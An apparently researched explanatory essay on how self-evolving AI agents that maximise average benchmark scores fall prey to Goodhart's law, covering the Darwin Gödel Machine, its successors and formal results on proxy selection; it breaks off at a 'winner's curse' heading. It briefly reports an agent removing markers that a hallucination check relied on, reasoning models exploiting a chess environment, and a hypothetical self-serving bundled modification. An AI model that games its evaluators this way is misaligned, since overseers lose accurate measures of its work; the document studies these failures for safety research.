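# Goodhart's law in self-evolving AI systems that maximise average performance over tasks

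## How self-evolving systems work and what they maximise

A self-evolving AI system changes parts of itself, such as its instructions, code or memory, and keeps the changes that raise its score on a set of tasks. The score is usually an average, for instance the share of programming problems it solves. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people use it as a target. A self-evolving system uses its average score as a target dozens of times in a single run, often with little human review in between. The score is only a measurable proxy for the intended goal, which is what the builders or users want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. Repeated selection can raise the score while the system meets the intended goal no better than before, or even less well.

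Most of these systems are agents, which are language models connected to tools. An agent's output can run a command or edit a file, and the result comes back as new input. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and everything around the model: prompts, memory, tools and the control code that determines what happens next. Many engineers now call this second part the harness. Changes to the harness are quick to make and easy to undo, while changes to the weights take far more computing and affect everything the model does.

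In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) count an agent as self-evolving only if it makes lasting changes to its weights, context, tools or architecture in response to its own experience or feedback, with the aim of doing better later. A chatbot that corrects itself during a conversation and then forgets the correction does not qualify. They also expect some self-initiated exploration, but set no strict threshold because full autonomy is still largely a goal for existing systems.

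### One turn of the cycle

Coding agents are the clearest example because software tests can check their work. Most of this research uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and the task counts as solved if the project's tests then pass.

Suppose the current version of an agent, the incumbent, attempts sixty such tasks and solves twenty. A language model (either the agent itself or a separate model) reads the logs of the failures and finds that the agent keeps damaging long files because its editing tool can only overwrite whole files. The model proposes a tool that replaces only a chosen passage. The agent writes this tool into its own code, and the modified version is the candidate.

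The candidate now attempts tasks too, and an evaluator scores it. The evaluator here is a test suite, but other systems use a checking program, a human or another language model acting as judge. An acceptance rule then compares the two versions. If the candidate solves twenty-four of the sixty tasks, it replaces the incumbent, and if it solves eighteen, the system drops the change. In the next cycle, the surviving version both attempts the tasks and writes a new modification.

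*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent at step *k* as a pair $A_k = (M, C_k)$, where *M* is a fixed model and $C_k$ is its harness. A modification *c* produces the candidate $A_k \oplus c$. If the candidate passes validation, it becomes $A_{k+1}$; otherwise $A_{k+1} = A_k$. Some real systems generate several candidates at once, and some store rejected candidates in case a later change builds on them. Nearly all real systems use a score to decide which versions to build on.

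### The objective in two forms

Cai and colleagues write down what an adopted change is supposed to raise:

$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,V(A,t)\,]$$

*A* is an agent, consisting of a model and its harness, and *t* is a task. The task distribution $\mathcal{D}$ gives the probability of each task the agent may meet. *V(A,t)* is the agent's expected score on task *t*. A language model can answer the same request differently on different runs, so *V* averages a reward between 0 and 1 over the agent's possible outputs. $\mathbb{E}$ then averages *V* over tasks, weighting each task by its probability. *J(A)* is therefore the agent's average utility, or its expected score on a task drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. If the reward is pass or fail, *J(A)* is the probability that the agent solves such a task.

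For example, if 70% of requests are bug fixes, which the agent gets right 90% of the time, and 30% are new features, which it gets right 40% of the time, then *J* = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Cai and colleagues call an adoption reliable only if the candidate has a higher *J* than the incumbent across everything users ask for, not just better results on the failures that prompted the change.

The survey by Gao and colleagues uses a different objective, which follows the agent while it changes:

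$$\max_f \sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j), \qquad \Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_j$ is task number *j* in a sequence that runs from 0 to *n*, and $\Pi_j$ is the agent when it starts that task. The utility function *U* scores the agent's performance on the task. It may measure only success, or also include other factors such as completion time. The trajectory $\tau_j$ is the record of what the agent observed and did, and $r_j$ is the feedback it received. The function *f* is the self-evolving strategy, which produces the next agent from the current agent, its trajectory and its feedback. The maximum is over *f*, so the designer looks for the strategy that gives the highest total utility across the whole sequence.

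*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies systems that closely fit this second form. An agent works through a stream of tasks and keeps a written memory. After each task, it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and a separate module updates the memory based on what happened. When the agent is scored on task 40, it already has notes from earlier tasks, and those notes would have been different if the tasks had come in a different order.

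If the agent never changes and the tasks are drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, the two objectives agree, since the expected sum is just *n* + 1 times *J(A)*. If the agent changes, the objectives can rank strategies differently. Suppose a cautious strategy produces an agent that scores 0.7 on every task, while an experimental one produces an agent that scores 0.5 on the first fifty tasks and 0.8 after that. Over a hundred tasks, the cautious strategy earns 70 points and the experimental one 65, although the experimental one ends with the better agent. Over a thousand tasks, the experimental strategy leads by 785 to 700. Researchers who build coding systems in this field mostly use the first objective, since they run the search in a laboratory and care about the final agent.

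Neither formula has a term for the intended goal. The builders can express it only through their choice of tasks and scoring function.

### From proof to benchmark scores

The strictest version of self-improvement relies on proofs instead of test scores. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program whose initial code includes a proof searcher and axioms about the hardware, the program itself, its surroundings and a utility function. The utility is usually the expected total of future rewards, though Schmidhuber notes that a designer could use the worst case instead. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would yield more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also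 shows that rewriting now is better than waiting.

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements cannot be proved from its axioms, and limits on time and memory put many other proofs out of reach. Agents built on a language model face a more practical obstacle, because whether an extra tool helps depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and nobody has axioms that describe this dependence.

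A proof that a change raises expected reward would take luck out of the decision to adopt it, because the theorem covers the whole expectation rather than a sample of tasks. But the theorem would be valid whether or not the reward tracks anything the builders care about. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms, for instance, adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1.

Twenty years later the Self-Taught Optimizer replaced the proof with an average over tasks. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start from an "improver", a short program that takes a solution to some problem, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one that scores highest. They rate an improver by its meta-utility:

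$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

*I* is the improver, *L* is the language model, and *D* is a collection of |*D*| training tasks, each with a scoring function *u* and a starting solution *s*. The improver works on each starting solution, the task's own function scores the result, and the meta-utility is the mean score. The hat over the *u* marks it as an estimate from a finite sample. The paper distinguishes this estimate from the true objective $\bar{u}(I)$, which is the same expression averaged over the whole task distribution, and derives conditions under which maximising the estimate nearly maximises the true objective. Much of the trouble with average scores comes from the difference between the estimate and the true objective.

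The self-improving step is $I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$. The improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve and the meta-utility as the function to increase. Zelikman and colleagues tried this on learning parity with noise, where a program must work out which bits of a ten-bit string determine its label, although some of the example labels are wrong. With GPT-4, mean performance on fresh instances rose over the first three rounds, but it fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improver from the GPT-4 runs also beat the original improver on five problems it had never worked on, but the gains were uneven. Its score was 75.1% against 21.2% on a logic problem, and only 22.1% against 20.6% on an assignment problem. Even with GPT-4, performance could fall during individual runs. Zelikman and colleagues point to two causes. The model's answers vary randomly, and a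 program that is good at improving other code need not be good at improving itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applies the idea to a complete coding agent, with benchmark results replacing Schmidhuber's proof. The agent rewrites its own Python code while the model's weights stay fixed. The agent starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

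The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only this simple one. Each iteration picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where α is its share of solved tasks and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. With no children, an agent that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5 and one that solves a fifth gets about 0.05. After four working children the stronger agent's weight drops to 0.1. The formula thus favours good agents that the search has not yet explored much, and it leaves every agent short of a perfect score some chance.

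A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent's weaknesses. On SWE-bench it reads the log of a failed attempt, the parent's faulty patch and the official tests, which the agent could not see while it worked. It is instructed to propose one general improvement that is not specific to any one repository. The parent implements the suggestion in its own code, which produces a child. The child is tested on ten tasks to check that it can still edit a codebase, then on fifty more, and the most promising children are tested on a total of 200.

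Any child that compiles and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. About half of the children met that standard on SWE-bench. The system later uses the scores to select parents, and the researchers use them to choose which agent to report as the best.

After 80 iterations over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in several programming languages, the full-benchmark score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from changes a human engineer might make: an editor that shows selected lines and replaces single passages, several attempts per task, and a step in which a model picks the best attempt. Much of the improvement depended on the archive. A variant of the system that always modified its latest agent reached 23.0% on SWE-bench, and one that always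 branched from the top scorer reached 39.7%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a stricter acceptance rule would have discarded them.

The loop depends on an assumption stated by Zhang and colleagues, that a system with a higher coding score is a better programmer and therefore better at improving itself, since self-modification is a programming task. One benchmark score thus serves as a proxy for both coding ability and the ability to improve further.

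These results are from 2025 and used models that are now old. Most successors keep the loop but change how it allocates evaluations or what the modifying agent can read. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by their own performance and that of all their descendants. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewing agent alongside the coding agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the Huxley system at 56.7% on sixty tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench also used to test the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the agent compare several past attempts before it edits itself. They report 78.3% on sixty Verified tasks and about 93% on Polyglot.

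Much of that rise comes from better models. Liu and colleagues' starting agent already solved 68.3% of the Verified tasks, more than the best agent of 2025, so self-modification added ten points. On Polyglot, self-modification added more than forty points.

The newest comparison, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), uses SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. It gave three methods the same starting agent, which solved 60.0% of sixty Pro tasks. A rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine raised this to 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 88.3%. The third method, ELITE, reached 85.6% without using task scores during the search. In each round it builds seven modifications separately, reads their code, merges the compatible ones and checks only that the result runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent scored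 63.3%, slightly below the starting agent's 64.0%, while ELITE's scored 73.3%. These estimates are rough, since they come from sixty Pro tasks and three runs per method, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of nearly 27 points on the tasks that guided its search did not carry over to Verified.

### Goodhart's law and the steps from goal to number

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated the law in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. His paper, titled "Problems of Monetary Management" according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, was about the new practice of setting targets for the money supply. Central banks had chosen their targets because those quantities had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. The relationships then broke down. The oil shock and inflation of the time would have weakened them anyway,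 but in Goodhart's recollection, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), the breakdown looked most extreme for the quantities the banks had targeted.

Goodhart's law states that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Goodhart meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", and later returned to it to examine European monetary policy (Goodhart, 2006). People usually credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the version most people know, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Her 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’* examined the auditing of British universities.

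In a self-evolving system, the regularity that Goodhart's law concerns is the link between the benchmark score and the intended goal. Among agents that nobody selected for their score, a higher score may well go with more useful work. The acceptance rule puts pressure on that link by selecting agents for their score. *AgentEvolver* (2025) describes an agent that invents its own practice tasks. Because the real task distribution and rewards are unknown beforehand, the system maximises a proxy built from generated tasks and rewards, and its design succeeds only if raising the proxy also raises the true objective. When a system uses a ready-made benchmark instead, somebody has still chosen the tasks and the scoring.

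Five steps lie between the intended goal and the final score. Each can fail independently, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, using a larger sample of tasks reduces the effect of luck but does not repair a faulty test suite.

1. Choice of tasks. The builders pick a kind of task to represent the work they care about, and the system gains nothing from getting better at whatever they left out.
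2. Sample of tasks. The system sees only a limited number of such tasks, so a candidate can win by luck or by fitting those particular ones; the Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the fifty tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark.
3. Evaluator. A candidate can raise its score through a flaw in the scoring, which is called gaming the evaluator, as when a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that a check for invented tool use relied on, an incident that Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes.
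4. Averaging. The mean can go up while the candidate fails tasks that the incumbent used to solve.
5. Deployment. Users bring different tasks, and tools and surroundings change, so the agent's deployment value, meaning how well it performs in real use, can fall while the recorded score stays the same.

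## Why selecting on a proxy can lose the goal

Choosing the highest scorer among several candidates favours good agents, but also agents whose scores are too high. How good the winner really is depends on the kinds of error in the score, which a short calculation can separate.

### Quality, evaluator error and luck

Write a candidate's average score on *n* tasks as

$$M = G + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

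*G* is the candidate's true quality, or how well it serves the intended goal. The shared error *b* is the amount the evaluator wrongly adds to or subtracts from the candidate's score on every task. For example, a judging model may score long answers too highly, and the candidate may always write long ones. The task errors $e_i$ vary by task and come from luck in which tasks are sampled and how the candidate happens to answer. *G*, *b* and $e_i$ are all deviations from the average candidate, so each has mean zero. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed, and each task error has variance *s*².

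The best estimate of *G* from *M* is then a fixed multiple *kM*. The right *k* makes the remainder *G* − *kM* uncorrelated with *M*, so *k* = Cov(*G*, *M*) / Var(*M*). Normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. Because the errors are independent of *G*, Cov(*G*, *M*) is just Var(*G*). The variances in the denominator add up, and averaging over *n* tasks shrinks the task error to *s*²/*n*:

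$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(b) + s^2/n}$$

Suppose candidates' true solve rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and let ten points be one unit, so Var(*G*) = 1. If an agent solves a task half the time, its pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of fifty points, so *s*² = 25. Suppose also that the evaluator's shared error varies as much as quality does, so Var(*b*) = 1. With 25 tasks, all three terms in the denominator equal 1, and only a third of an observed gain is expected to be real. A candidate that scores 15 points above the average is therefore expected to be 5 points better. With 100 tasks, the expected improvement is 6.7 points. With unlimited tasks it is 7.5 points, because more tasks remove the luck but not the evaluator's shared error, which accounts for the other half of the observed gain.

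Builders can correct for this kind of shrinkage with Bayes' rule, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged if all candidates face the same number of tasks, but can reverse it if they don't. With the variances above, a candidate 20 points ahead on 25 tasks has an expected real lead of 6.7 points, while one 16 points ahead on 100 tasks has an expected real lead of 7.1. This matters for systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gave its most promising agents more tasks than the rest.

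The correction requires Var(*b*), which cannot be estimated from benchmark scores alone. Repeated runs on different tasks give *s*² and the sum Var(*G*) + Var(*b*), but not the two terms separately. If a second evaluator's errors are independent of the first's, and the two score the same candidates on separate tasks, the covariance of their scores equals Var(*G*). Subtracting this from the sum gives Var(*b*).

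Shared error accumulates over repeated rounds. Suppose a system adopts ten changes in a row, each with an observed gain of three units on 25 fresh tasks, and their effects add up. On average, each gain consists of one unit of quality, one of shared error and one of luck. When the builders retest the final agent on new tasks, the luck disappears and the agent scores twenty units above the start, but only ten of those units are gains in quality. The other ten are shared error, which results from the agent's design and therefore also appears on held-out tasks graded by the same evaluator.

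### When stricter selection helps, stops helping or does harm

In the normal model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so selecting on the score is inefficient but still raises expected quality. This is no longer guaranteed if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows.

Suppose candidates' true solve rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of ten points. The evaluator is exact, except that one candidate in a thousand, good or bad, triggers a flaw that marks every task as solved. If the builders keep the top 10% of candidates by measured score, the true solve rate of that group averages about 57%. If they keep the top 1%, it averages about 64%. If they keep the top 0.1%, almost all of the group triggered the flaw, and its true solve rate averages 40%, the same as for candidates picked at random.

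The general version concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of exceeding a value *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. When the sum of quality and a heavy-tailed error is very large, the error usually makes up nearly all of it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results for a simple model of selection that keeps everything scoring above a threshold, which is close to what an acceptance rule does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same model for particular distributions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) lets the error depend on quality.

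Selection keeps helping under fairly mild conditions if the error has thin tails. Kwa and colleagues assume that the error is independent of quality and that its chance of exceeding *t* + 1 becomes negligible next to its chance of exceeding *t*. A normal error meets this condition. If quality has a finite mean and no upper bound, expected quality then rises without limit as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow a normal error to have covariance *c* with quality, and the share of the score that is real becomes

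$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) + 2c}$$

They assume that quality varies more than the error does, which keeps this fraction positive. They call the result "benign" because expected quality keeps rising even though the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates goes to zero. Heavy-tailed errors can also be harmless if quality has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in this case, when both follow power laws, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1.

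Selection stops helping when the error has the heavier tail. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues again assumes independence and a finite mean for quality. The error must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and its tail must exceed that of quality by more than a factor of *t*. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of candidates above it then returns to the average of all candidates. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it behaves this way over its range. In a milder case from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. With an average error of 0.1, expected quality rises to about 0.90 and then levels off.

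Stricter selection can lower quality when the error follows a power law. With quality again spread evenly between 0 and 1, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that as the threshold rises, expected quality first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average with no selection. A poor candidate needs a bigger error to pass the threshold, and power-law errors that exceed a high value tend to exceed it by a lot. Suppose the density of the error falls as $x^{-5}$ and the threshold is 2. Candidates of quality 0 that pass will have an average score of 2.67, while those of quality 1 will average 2.33, so the worse candidates score higher among those that pass.

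A strong overall correlation between score and goal gives little protection when errors are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with such errors and a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can already backfire, and that safely keeping the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their rough formula implies that selection starts to backfire only when it keeps about one candidate in fifty billion. A search that reports the best of eighty agents keeps about the top 1%, so its risk of backfiring depends heavily on which kind of error its evaluator makes.

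If the proxy's error is independent of quality, the candidates that pass the threshold are on average at least as good as the whole pool, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. This is a weak guarantee for a self-evolving agent, because many of the proposed modifications in its pool are bad. For example, half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents failed its basic checks on SWE-bench. Replacing a good current agent with an average candidate would make the system much worse.

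If the proxy's error depends on quality, selecting on the proxy can do worse than picking at random. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality averages 1, and large errors occur mostly in low-quality candidates. For one choice of parameters, candidates scoring above 20 have an expected quality of about 0.0025. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates. Expected quality then falls without limit as selection tightens. Checking the average error of such an evaluator would reveal no bias.

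Selection can also fail when errors have thin tails, if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe an evaluator that scores very good and very bad candidates exactly but adds normal noise to the scores of those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then come from this middling group. They give the limit of expected quality as 0, but it works out to 1, the top of the noisy range, because the better candidates in that group are still more likely to get very high scores. With either limit, quality stops improving as selection gets stricter, whereas it would keep rising if the normal noise were independent of quality.

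Reward models are the classic experimental case. Developers fit a reward model to people's preferences and then train a language model to raise its score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared this proxy score with a separate "gold" score that stood in for real quality. As training raised the proxy score, the gold score first rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues later examined open reward models. One of these, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the distribution of scores looked roughly normal, so thin-tailed. Thin tails should have prevented the decline if the reward model's errors were independent of quality, so they suspect that the two were dependent. They also say that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

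Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply the same reasoning to sampling error, which they treat as a second source of misspecification. They argue that harmful overoptimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves out. They also argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because nobody can write the goal as a formula. This is an argument from plausibility, and the theorems behind it cover only particular distributions. Builders of a coding agent can also have engineers grade a sample of the top candidates at intervals. This can show when the search has passed the turning point, though it will not predict when that will happen.

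### Four mechanisms

The tail results describe the size of the errors, but not their causes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Its examples include wind speeds, school tests and a bounty on cobras, but each mechanism has a counterpart in self-improvement.

In the normal model, selecting for a noisy score also selects for noise, an effect called regressional Goodhart. A candidate might replace the incumbent because it passed a few borderline runs by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

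In extremal Goodhart, selection moves candidates into a region where the relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Suppose a judging model's scores closely match engineers' ratings on patches of up to 100 lines. If the search then favours agents that write 2,000-line patches, the earlier match is poor evidence that the model scores these longer patches accurately. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

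Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with the goal, but changing the measure does not change the goal. For example, careful agents may write more tests and also fix more bugs, so the number of tests predicts quality. If the builders add that number to the score, a candidate can raise its score by writing trivial tests without fixing more bugs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give a similar example for reward models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better.

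Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. If the model proposing changes came to favour a larger token allowance for itself, it could put the allowance in the same modification as a useful editing tool, and the acceptance rule would adopt both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned against extrapolating their results to stronger ones. Models have since become strong enough. Maier and colleagues cite reasoning models that exploited flaws in a chess environment to register wins against a stronger opponent.

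### Proxies that can never mislead

Some proxies might be safe however hard a system optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for such proxies in reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected true reward and $J_2$ its expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

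$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if moving from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If a proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse result above a better one, so it is unhackable. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because it then ranks cleaning the attic (worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2).

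Such safe proxies are rare when policies can vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open region, meaning it includes some policy and every small adjustment to it, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not help, because the smaller set still contains an open region.

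For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a proxy that is unhackable and informative without copying the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, suppose three agents have true quality 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. A proxy that scores them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 is unhackable because it only gives the last two equal scores, but one that scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 is hackable because it reverses the order of the last two.

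A search over harness code compares a finite list of programs, often fewer than a hundred, so the hopeful result applies. It offers little practical help, because the proof starts from the true reward and adjusts it until two policies tie, and builders who knew the true reward would not need a proxy. When a system changes the model's weights, the impossibility result comes closer to applying, because weights can vary almost continuously.

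Both results also assume that the policies run in the same environment under either reward. A benchmark usually runs agents in a test environment that differs from the users' environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies errors in the model of the environment instead of in the reward. It shows by counterexample that the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy for finite sets of policies are not enough when the model has such errors.

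Conversely, a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. Under the definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if no search would ever compare them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition may be too strict and suggest weighting each wrongly ordered pair by how likely an optimiser is to encounter it.

### Effort moves to what the evaluator measures

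Economists studied a related problem in employment contracts. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several duties shift effort away from the ones that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt their model to AI agents. Quality has *N* dimensions, of which the evaluator measures only *K*. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all of them, with diminishing returns on each. The builders give dimension *i* the weight $w_i$, and the evaluator rewards each measured dimension with weight $r_i$. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

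$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluator measures dimension } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluator's rewards drive the agent's behaviour, as opposed to goals the agent already shares with the builders. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into unmeasured dimensions than the builders would want, and that total quality falls below what the same budget could achieve.

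Suppose correctness and readability matter equally in code, but the evaluator measures only correctness. Quality on each is the square root of the effort put into it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. An even split would give 7.1 on each, or 14.1 in total. With λ = 0.8, the weights are 1 for correctness and 0.2 for readability, so the agent puts about 96 units into correctness and 4 into readability. Correctness rises to 9.8, so the measured score improves, but readability falls to 2.0 and the total to 11.8.

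In a search over harnesses, this can happen without any agent responding to incentives, because the acceptance rule keeps versions that use their limited tokens and steps for whatever raises the score. The language model inside the harness may still write readable code out of habit from its training, and the term with 1 − λ represents such habits.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, which self-evolving agents often write for themselves. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions and twenty give at least 210. Unless evaluation resources grow at least with the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions the evaluator covers falls towards zero.

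Their conclusion that distortion must grow as coverage falls does not follow from their model. If the square-root example is extended to a thousand equally important dimensions and only one is measured, the agent loses less than 1% of the achievable total. It puts only about 2% of its effort into the measured dimension and, because of its own goals, divides the rest evenly among the others. Low coverage does the most damage when λ is close to 1, because almost nothing except the score then shapes the agent's behaviour.

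### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a theorem about how much information a proxy must contain to be safe when a very capable agent optimises it. The paper considers objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes such a proxy in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

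They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy anyone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over. The second is the true value when a fully informed agent optimises a reward unrelated to what people want. In the cases that concern them, the second is much lower, because the agent is competent enough to rearrange the world to pursue an arbitrary target. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ set between the two.

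To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must share at least this much information with the true reward:

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits about the true reward $r^*$ that the proxy $\hat{r}$ contains. On the right, *p* is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one chosen outcome, averaged over possible environments. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best unrelated objective. The factor $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two biased coins are, one with probability $V^\dagger$ of heads and the other with probability $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$. If the threshold $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs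 at least 2.3 million bits. The number is large because most individual outcomes are unattainable, so the proxy has to rank many fallback options correctly.

The strongest assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that share the same reward. They argue that the number of bits required would remain very large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their argument depends on another idealisation, that all the outcomes in a group are exactly equally attainable. Real preferences have far more structure than either version allows, so the theorem is of little use for estimating how many bits an actual coding benchmark would need.

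A second theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimisation. It adds a penalty that keeps the agent's behaviour close to the best uninformed policies. A parameter λ (unrelated to the λ in Wang and Huang's model) sets how strongly the agent pursues the proxy despite this penalty. If the designer can supply any bits at all, there is a proxy and a level of λ at which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline. The only further condition is that some of the best uninformed policies may truly be better than others. The theorem does not identify the right proxy or level of λ.

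Today's searches over agent designs are closer to this limited setting than to the first theorem. They try tens or hundreds of modifications, mostly without changing the model's weights, so behaviour stays fairly close to the original model's. However, the limit comes from the search budget and the models' abilities, and both are increasing. A benchmark that was useful for improving a weak agent over eighty iterations could become misleading for a stronger agent over eighty thousand, even with the same tasks and scoring.

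The first theorem also leaves two kinds of protection possible. It assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so it does not cover designers who revise the tasks and scoring as they watch the agent work. It also applies only to objectives that judge outcomes, so it does not cover rules that restrict actions directly, such as a ban on editing the test files whatever score the edit would bring.

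## Overfitting to the tasks in the benchmark

Even when an evaluator marks every answer correctly, choosing versions by their scores on a limited set of tasks exaggerates progress.

### The winner's curse

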